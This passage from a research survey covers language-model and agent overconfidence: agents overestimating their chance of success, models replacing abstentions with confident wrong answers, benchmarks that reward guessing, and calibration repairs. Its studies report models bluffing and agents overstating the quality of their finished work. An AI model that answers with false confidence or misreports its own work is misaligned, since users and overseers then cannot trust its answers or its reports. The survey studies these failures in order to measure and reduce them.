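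All the models remained overconfident, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure and greatly increased their profits. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The gains came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since AUROC improved only slightly, and for several smaller models it fell. Declining more contracts helps even a model with modest discrimination, because the contracts it declines are more often ones it would have failed.

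Given their estimates, the models chose fairly consistently. For each level of past profit, a single confidence cutoff reproduced most of a model's decisions. Someone indifferent to risk would use a cutoff of 50%, since the possible gain and loss are equal. At a cutoff p, the value of gaining a dollar and the cost of losing one balance:

p × (value of a gain) = (1 − p) × (cost of a loss)

A cutoff of 70% therefore implies that losing a dollar counts 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found such risk aversion in every model they tested. But a model that had learned to discount its own inflated estimates would also use a high cutoff, so its decisions alone can't show whether it is risk-averse or correcting for overconfidence.

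The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it would be in real work. The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts also came only from tasks that either all or none of the original models had solved, which leaves out the borderline tasks that are hardest to forecast.

### Updating during a task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it learns more about a task. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude agents, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a software project. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) and gave a new forecast after each.

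All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first improved AUROC. But it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and AUROC then dropped below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after the work was finished than after the first step for only four of the ten agents. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

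Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro and took the estimates from a separate copy of the same model, which could read the files but not run any code. These are the average estimates at each stage:

| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% through | 50% | 75% | After |
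|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop did not help distinguish them. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell further on the successes (46 points compared with 38). The model's average confidence rose from 17% to 61% once the reviewing copy was given a finished patch, so the earlier low confidence may have been mostly because the work was unfinished. AUROC was slightly higher before the task (0.53 to 0.64) than after it (0.51 to 0.58), but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

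The two studies differ in who makes the estimate, which models they test and which tasks they use. Any of these differences could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. In both studies, seeing more of the work often did not make the forecast more informative.

Part of the reason may be that agents change course. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models on research questions that take many web searches. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through, compared with 0.85 at the end. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, agents changed search direction at least once in 87% of attempts. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% after it combined the clues differently and found the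 right man. Stopping the agent when it was least confident would have ended a successful attempt.

A rule that intervened halfway through an attempt whenever the agent's confidence was below 90% would catch 96% of the failures. But only 64% of the attempts it flagged would have failed, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all attempts. Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low.

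Early confidence predicted success better on tasks done in a computer terminal, where AUROC at the halfway point was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a bad search. On the research questions, larger models' confidence was no better at separating successes from failures. Kimi K2.6, the largest model at 1 trillion parameters, had an average final AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the smallest, which has 27 billion.

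Agents also overestimate the quality of work they have finished. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models read the logs of their own engineering attempts and overestimated their scores on hidden test cases. When the hidden cases deliberately differed from those available during development, the models predicted a drop in score only 27% as large as the actual one.

### Small and large models on terminal tasks

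*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a much clearer ordering by capability. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, the second of which is a version of the first trained further on terminal tasks. Each model gave its probability of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They estimated true success rates from up to 32 attempts per task.

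In the table, TBLite is a set of 100 terminal tasks, and TB2.1 (Terminal-Bench 2.1) is a harder set of 89. Each prediction is the success rate plus the published overconfidence, so it is approximate.

| Model | Success, TBLite | Predicted | Overconfidence (points) | Success, TB2.1 | Predicted | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 86% | 13 | 62.3% | 77% | 15 |
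| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 77% | 22 | 31.5% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 80% | 38 | 21.6% | 63% | 41 |

On TBLite, the models' predictions differ by only 9 points while their success rates differ by 31, so the ordering mostly reflects how often each model succeeds. For example, between the two small models, which are the same size, further training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average prediction by about 3, reducing overconfidence by 16 points.

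TB2.1 was harder, and the models' predictions fell nearly as much as their success rates, so overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. But their estimates for individual tasks could be far off. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Those two estimates would make sense if models judge how hard a task is for language models in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides broader evidence for this. On four tests of behaviour, leading models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of small models, and their predictions fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as the leading models' own.

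On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had predicted its true average success rate for every task, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. All three therefore did worse than this constant prediction, though GLM-5.2 only slightly.

Suvarna and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Barkan and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from capability. Suvarna and colleagues report overconfidence and Brier scores, both of which tend to improve with the success rate, but no AUROC for the forecasts. Their comparison also includes only one large model, from a different family, whereas Barkan and colleagues compared models within families and ranked them by general benchmark scores. The studies also used different tasks and prompts. With these differences, their orderings of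 models can't be placed on one scale.

There is better evidence that the larger model can tell good finished attempts from bad ones. For each TBLite task, all three models picked the attempt they judged most promising from the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2's choices were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax-9B, 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and 42.0% for a random choice. Differences in the work being judged can't explain this result, since every model saw the same attempts.

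### How an overestimate changes the decision to start

Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and a failed attempt costs $15 in wasted time and repairs. With a success probability p, the expected gain from starting is:

10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

An agent should therefore start only if p is above 0.6. An agent that matched Qwen3.5-9B's averages on TBLite would predict an 80% chance of success and start, expecting to gain $5. Its true chance would be 42%, so it would lose $4.50 on average. An agent that matched GLM-5.2's averages would predict 86% and also start. Its true chance of 73% is above the cutoff, so its overconfidence wouldn't change the decision, and it would gain about $3.20 on average.

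Now suppose a person could do the task for a net gain of $4. Starting is better than asking for help only if 25p − 15 is more than 4, which requires p above 0.76. Both agents should ask for help, but they start because their predictions are above 0.76. An overestimate leads to the wrong choice when the cutoff lies between the true chance of success and the predicted one, so even a moderately overconfident agent can choose wrongly if the alternative is good enough.

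### Training confidence on the outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to make better forecasts by scoring the confidence at every step against the result of the whole attempt. In the main experiment, the agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated environment described in text. The training works as follows:

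1. The agent attempts each task six times. With every action, it states its confidence c that the attempt will succeed.
2. A program marks the attempt as a success (Y = 1) or a failure (Y = 0), and every step in it gets the same mark.
3. Each step earns a confidence reward of 1 − (c − Y)². A confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails.
4. GRPO adjusts the model according to how far the outcome and the step's total reward r are above or below the averages for that task, (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄).

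The confidence reward is based on the Brier score and, like it, is a proper scoring rule. The total reward also includes a small reward for stating the confidence in the right format and another that discourages uniform or extreme values. Hathidara tried four versions.

ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of the tasks. But much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Failed attempts had many more steps than successful ones, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and always reporting 6% would have given an ECE near zero. In two of the four versions, the agent became underconfident at the start of its attempts. Its mean confidence over the first three steps was 10% or 11%, although nearly 20% of those steps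 belonged to successful attempts.

After training, confidence also better distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. AUROC on the first three steps of each attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the tenth of these steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% came from successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

The agent could have improved by recognising easier tasks or when an attempt was going well. To separate these possibilities, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Within tasks, early AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version met his preset standard for improvement. The training therefore seems more useful for deciding which tasks to start than for deciding when to abandon an attempt.

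An earlier test on recorded attempts shows why this separation matters. Training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence over all steps from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the text game TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated shop. But a simple predictor that used only the step number and the output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so it predicted outcomes better than the trained agent's confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld.

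Live training in TextWorld improved early discrimination between attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps. A control run that rewarded only the format left it unclear whether the confidence reward caused the improvement. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

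## Do confident errors become commoner or harder to spot as models improve?

A confident error does most harm when nobody notices it. How often that happens depends on three quantities, which can move in different directions as models improve:

- errors per question asked, meaning the share of all questions that get a wrong answer
- the share of failures that are wrong answers, meaning wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions
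- the share of errors that a reader notices

The figures in this table are invented. Two models each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 5 |
| Errors per question asked | 30% | 20% |
| Share of failures that are wrong answers | 50% | 80% |
| Share of errors that readers notice | 60% | 30% |
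| Errors that nobody notices | 12 | 14 |

The newer model makes a third fewer errors, but readers miss a larger share of them, so slightly more go unnoticed than with the older model. When the newer model can't give the right answer, it is also much more likely to give a wrong one than to abstain. If readers had noticed half of its errors, only 10 would have gone unnoticed, so whether unnoticed errors increase depends on how many errors the model makes and what share readers notice.

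Most of the studies below classify each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. They count a wrong answer the same way whether the model wrote "1961" or "I would guess 1961", so their error counts include some errors that the model hedged.

### How wrong answers replaced abstentions

The best-known evidence that models became less cautious comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models (from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4), ten LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models. The five tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming text, for example by shifting the times in a conference programme. They phrased each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

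Larger models and post-trained models gave more right answers. But post-trained models also gave many more wrong answers than base models, because abstentions fell by more than right answers rose. GPT-4 hardly ever abstained. Among base models, wrong answers became more common with size, both per question asked and as a share of failures. So even the first of the three quantities got worse in this study.

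However, the study counts as abstention not only refusals and admissions of ignorance but any other output that doesn't answer the question. Most of the base models' abstentions were of this last kind, so some of the apparent loss of caution is just models learning to answer. Post-trained models admitted ignorance more often in some cases, but not consistently, and not nearly enough to offset the overall fall in abstention. Still, a plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than an irrelevant continuation.

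Abstaining would reduce a model's usefulness less if the model did it mainly on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues put all five tasks on a common difficulty scale, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but models mostly didn't abstain more. Models also failed on some very easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Someone who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers correctly may see little reason to check its addition of short numbers, where it can still make mistakes.

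*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) looked at what models produce when they run out of facts. Each prompt started a numbered list of 25 items on a topic with far fewer true answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Small Pythia models mostly repeated items they had already listed. Larger ones gave more correct answers and repeated fewer items, but they also invented more. The same shift occurred within a single model as pretraining went on.

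The researchers then replaced the subjects of real questions with made-up names, so that no true answer existed. One prompt began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, who isn't a known manga artist. None of the models abstained, and invented items made up about 15% of the output from Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones.

This test is harsh because the prompt states that 25 items exist and a base model is trained to continue text, so it is better evidence of how models fail than of how often a chatbot would fail. Instruction tuning generally led to more invention and less repetition, but the chat version of Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject, so it produced fewer items of every kind. Choosing tokens with some randomness, a common way to prevent repetition, also led to more invented items, so the output looks better but its failures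 are harder to see.

### Rates in newer models

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, and their newest model dates from 2023. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran several newer models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For the first four models below, two scores were published, accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate, and the other columns are calculated from those.

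| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro is the most accurate of the six models, and only GPT-5-mini makes fewer errors per question. But when Gemini 3 Pro doesn't answer correctly, it almost always gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 gives far fewer correct answers but makes about as many errors, because it abstains on a third of the questions. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how often it abstains.

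The two small OpenAI models differ even more. The newer one, GPT-5-mini, is slightly less accurate than o4-mini but makes about a quarter as many errors. So the shift that Zhou and colleagues observed is reversible, at least in a small model. Kalai and colleagues, in a summary of their own work, also reject the idea that only larger models can avoid such errors.

GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the answers it had already been giving stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

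SimpleQA's questions are about obscure details, such as the years in which a 19th-century Mexican politician was vice president, so these error rates are probably much higher than they would be on everyday questions. The six models are also no longer the latest. For newer versions of three of them, the website Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" on the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

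These figures are second-hand, and the 86% is easy to mistake for an error rate. The same page gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so the 86% can't be a share of all questions. If it is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (0.86 × 43%).

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' bound on pretraining errors explains why a base model states falsehoods about arbitrary facts. Developers could in principle train the finished model to abstain instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random.

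Guessing when unsure can raise a model's accuracy substantially. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% under instructions that only right answers counted. A developer whose model abstains instead gives up those 9 points on any leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench and HLE, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale of 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that a reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6 and an unhelpful one only 3 or 4. Automatic graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

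The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If an error costs L points and abstaining scores 0, then the expected score of an answer is:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the examiner therefore sets:

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. A threshold of zero gives ordinary grading. The examiner can create the same incentives without negative scores by awarding 1 point for a right answer, the threshold value for abstaining and 0 for an error.

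Even a small penalty for errors can change a ranking. In the SimpleQA results above, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points per error.

Error penalties are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that existing benchmarks should adopt the rule. They doubt that separate tests for false answers can change much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Without a stated threshold, nobody can tell whether a model should answer when it is 60% confident.

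To test the effect on developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple safeguard to the four large models in the table. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This lowered error rates by 10 to 32 percentage points, including a drop from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. But accuracy also fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the scoring included a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score.

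It also slightly raised accuracy when the question included a statement that errors carried no penalty. But in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that a model graded on accuracy can abstain without lowering its score.

When wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Penalising wrong answers can reveal this kind of overconfidence, but a model can only respond well to the penalty if it can recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

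Benchmarks plausibly cause guessing, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by scores on them. But the experiment shows only which version of a model would win under each scoring rule. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from benchmarks rather than other causes, such as people's preference for replies that sound sure. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when a test states one may still guess in ordinary use.

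### Do errors multiply faster in bigger models?

In the July 2026 preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti makes the stronger claim that bigger models are less reliable because false statements build up faster within their answers. He had models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families write long factual answers without extended reasoning. A Claude model split each answer into separate claims and checked them, using web search for two of the three question sets.

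His main measure, which he calls degradation, is the relative rise in the error rate from the start of an answer to its end:

degradation = (error rate at end − error rate at start) / error rate at start

On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, degradation rose about elevenfold from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, are approximate because he estimated the starting rate and the relative rise with different statistical models.

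| Qwen3 parameters | Error rate at start | Degradation | Error rate at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model has the lowest error rate at both the start and the end of an answer. Its degradation is high partly because the measure divides the increase in error rate by a small starting rate. A rise from 5% to 15% counts as a 200% increase, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4-billion-parameter model, which has middling accuracy.

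Chakrabarti replies that errors become significantly more frequent as an answer goes on in 20 of 22 combinations of model and question set. That is good evidence that long answers get worse, but it doesn't show that the problem grows with model size. His fitted slopes are more useful for that question because they measure the change in log odds rather than dividing by the starting rate. On LongFact++, the slope was 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 1.00 at 4 billion parameters and 1.14 at 32 billion, so most of the increase occurred by 4 billion parameters.

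Model size helps less on the other question sets. On questions about people, places and things from real chat logs, the estimated error rate at the end of an answer fell only from about 92% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 85% for the largest. The 32-billion-parameter model also had a slightly lower share of supported claims than the 14-billion one, both on this set and on a set of biographies. The two sets cover only 48 and 64 topics, so these drops could be noise.

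The claim that errors multiply has a second measure behind it, which is how much likelier a false claim is after another false claim than after a true one. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 at 8 billion parameters:

| Qwen3 parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
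| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Both error rates again fall with size, while their ratio rises. The smallest model's ratio couldn't have been above 1.35, since a rate of 74% can't rise beyond 100%. False claims may also follow one another because part of a topic is obscure, even if the first error doesn't cause the second.

Chakrabarti tested causation by using a larger model to adjust the smaller one's token probabilities as it wrote, making tokens less likely where the two models disagreed unusually strongly. False claims after the first one fell by 35% to 74%. This suggests the disagreements matter, but the adjustment also gives the smaller model information from a better-informed one, so it doesn't cleanly test whether one error leads to more.

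For a reader who wants to know whether a given claim is true, the larger model is more reliable at every point in a LongFact++ answer. But it can mislead a reader who checks the opening and trusts the rest. The 32-billion-parameter model's error rate at the end of an answer is about two and a half times its rate at the start, whereas the smallest model is visibly poor throughout.

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, so it is low when sampled confidence is high. In each of the four Qwen3 models tested, it was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in an answer. A program that flags claims with high semantic entropy would therefore tend to miss the later errors, which were far more numerous than the first ones.

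Semantic entropy on first errors also fell as model size increased, from 0.365 to 0.255. It probably fell on true claims too, so the drop doesn't show that semantic entropy is worse at distinguishing errors in bigger models. All the labels depend on a Claude model's judgement, with no human check, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

### What readers notice

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the errors. They recruited participants online, most of them not experts, to mark model outputs as right, wrong or abstained, or to answer "unsure". Participants seldom accepted wrong answers on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, they accepted too many wrong answers at every level of difficulty, even when they recognised that a question was hard.

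The article gives no overall percentage of errors missed. According to the news site Futurism, participants misjudged answers 10% to 40% of the time. That range seems to include right answers marked as wrong, so it can't be used as the share of errors missed. The published results are also broken down by task and difficulty, not by model. They show that people overlook many plausible errors, but not that newer models' errors are harder to spot.

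The wording of an answer can also make it harder to check. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanation, and they trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. A fluent explanation can accompany a right or a wrong answer, so it does little to help a reader who doesn't know the subject judge whether the answer is right.

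Readers may also miss a larger share of errors just because models make fewer obvious ones. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and its successor makes 5 obvious and 8 subtle ones. A reader who finds only the obvious errors would miss a third of the first model's errors and more than 60% of the second's, even though the number missed falls from 10 to 8.

That benefit disappears if people check less or rely on the model for more. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises this concern about models that are right often enough for users to stop checking facts. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 100 answers, spread evenly, and a reader carefully checks half of the answers. About 15 errors go unchecked. If a better model makes 20 errors but the reader checks only a tenth of its answers, about 18 go unchecked.

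It is still unclear whether errors have become harder to spot. To test this directly, researchers could show the same readers errors that weaker and stronger models made on the same questions, and count how many the readers notice. Some trials would keep the length and tone of the answers constant. Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations but used too few models to reveal a trend with capability.

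## Which repairs work, and for which models?

Most repairs bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy on questions like those used for the repair. They differ more in whether confidence also becomes more useful for identifying errors, and whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. The simplest repairs adjust the confidence of a finished model, while others train the model further or change the reward during reinforcement learning.

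### Adjusting a finished model's probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct calibration after RLHF. It flattens a model's answer probabilities using a single number, T, without changing which answers the model chooses. Researchers choose T by trying values on graded questions and keeping the one that gives the lowest calibration error.

Temperature scaling adds little discrimination because it uses no new information about which answers are right. With two options, as in P(True), it preserves the order of the confidences, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options, the order can shift slightly. Suppose a model assigns its answer to one question a probability of 0.62, with the rest split evenly among three rivals, and its answer to another question 0.60, with the rest on a single rival. With T = 2, these confidences become 0.42 and 0.55, which reverses their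 order. The reversal depends only on how the model spread the remaining probability, and it may or may not help identify errors.

The correction can fail on new tasks because T reflects how overconfident the model was on the old ones. Suppose a model's P(True) is 0.95 for every answer, and 70% of its answers are right. A T of about 3.5 lowers 0.95 to 0.70. If P(True) is still 0.95 on new tasks, the corrected confidence is 30 points too high on a harder task with 40% accuracy and 20 points too low on an easier one with 90% accuracy.

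*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* tested temperature scaling on four preference-trained open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities by 42% to 60% on question sets like those used to choose the temperature. On ARC-Challenge, which was not used to choose it, the reduction ranged from 12% for Olmo 2 to 74% for Vicuna.

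Stated confidence may be harder to repair with temperature scaling. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that it generally remained poorly calibrated after scaling.

### Fine-tuning on the right answers

The main proposal in *Restoring Calibration* is to return to log loss and fine-tune the model after preference training. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the near-certainty a model learns about preferred replies, which carries over to answer letters, right or wrong. The researchers trained each model to predict the letter of the correct answer on 3,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam and a science test. Log loss is largest when a model is confident and wrong, so this training should mainly reduce confidence in wrong answers.

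The table shows ECE before and after each repair:

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

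Fine-tuning improved calibration mostly by lowering confidence, with a smaller contribution from higher accuracy. On the first group of questions, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, while the sum of accuracy and ECE (a stand-in for mean confidence) fell by 6 to 15 points. The fine-tuned models also remained about as good at general chat. GPT-4 chose their replies over the original models' between 46% and 62% of the time.

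Fine-tuning isn't clearly better than temperature scaling. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did about as well as fine-tuning for Llama and better for Vicuna. On the first group of questions, it did better for all four models as measured by classwise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one. The researchers didn't measure AUROC, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning made errors easier to identify. They also chose models with notably poor calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model because its calibration was already decent.

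*Restoring Calibration* also distinguishes models that can become calibrated without losing accuracy from those that can't. The threshold is the highest accuracy that any version of the model can have with an ECE of zero. If that is 60%, a version with 55% accuracy is "calibratable", because some perfectly calibrated version is at least as accurate, while a version with 65% accuracy is "non-calibratable", because no version that accurate has an ECE of zero. The threshold depends on the kind of model, so this is not a distinction between weak and strong models.

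To study the second case, the researchers trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy on the first group of questions rose by 17 to 23 points, to 83% for Llama. Because training for accuracy alone left calibration poor, they added a penalty, which works as follows:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its answer.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
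3. Set that accuracy as the target confidence for every question in the bin.
4. Train the model on the right answers while penalising the squared distance from the targets, then repeat.

With this penalty, every model had a higher ECE (0.047 to 0.099) than after the simpler fine-tuning. The large gain in accuracy did not extend to ARC-Challenge, where the two methods were about equally accurate.

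The results are consistent with a trade-off but don't establish a threshold. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate one for a given architecture. Ordinary ECE doesn't imply a strict limit either, since a model of any accuracy can reach zero ECE by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. The "non-calibratable" label therefore reflects what a training method can achieve more than what is possible.

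### Training a model to judge answers

Another approach keeps the model's answers unchanged and trains a separate estimator of whether each one is right. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022, and Kapoor and colleagues studied how much data it takes. They collected about 20,000 answers from LLaMA 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and had each one graded. They then trained an adapter on each model to predict "yes" or "no" for whether a proposed answer to a question was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

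A penalty for changing the model's ordinary predictions lowered ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, averaged over six models, while AUROC hardly changed (0.702 to 0.716). About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. A small classifier on the unmodified model's internal activations worked fairly well for multiple choice but not for answers in the model's own words.

Unlike temperature scaling, this training improved discrimination. Among the open models Kapoor and colleagues tested, the best model without this training had a lower AUROC than the worst model with it. The skill also transferred to unfamiliar subjects and between question formats, though more easily from free answers to multiple choice than the reverse. The trained models gave lower confidence to questions with no known answer.

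One model can judge another's answers. Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA 2 7B's answers were right better than LLaMA 2 7B itself did. A developer could therefore use an open model to judge answers from a closed one. Judges work partly by recognising topics where answers are often wrong. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, the judge could learn only from the questions. It still did about as well as the small classifier, but much worse than a judge trained on the real answers.

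### Rewards that score confidence

The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward called RLCR, which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = z − (q − z)²

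At a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. Now suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is:

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

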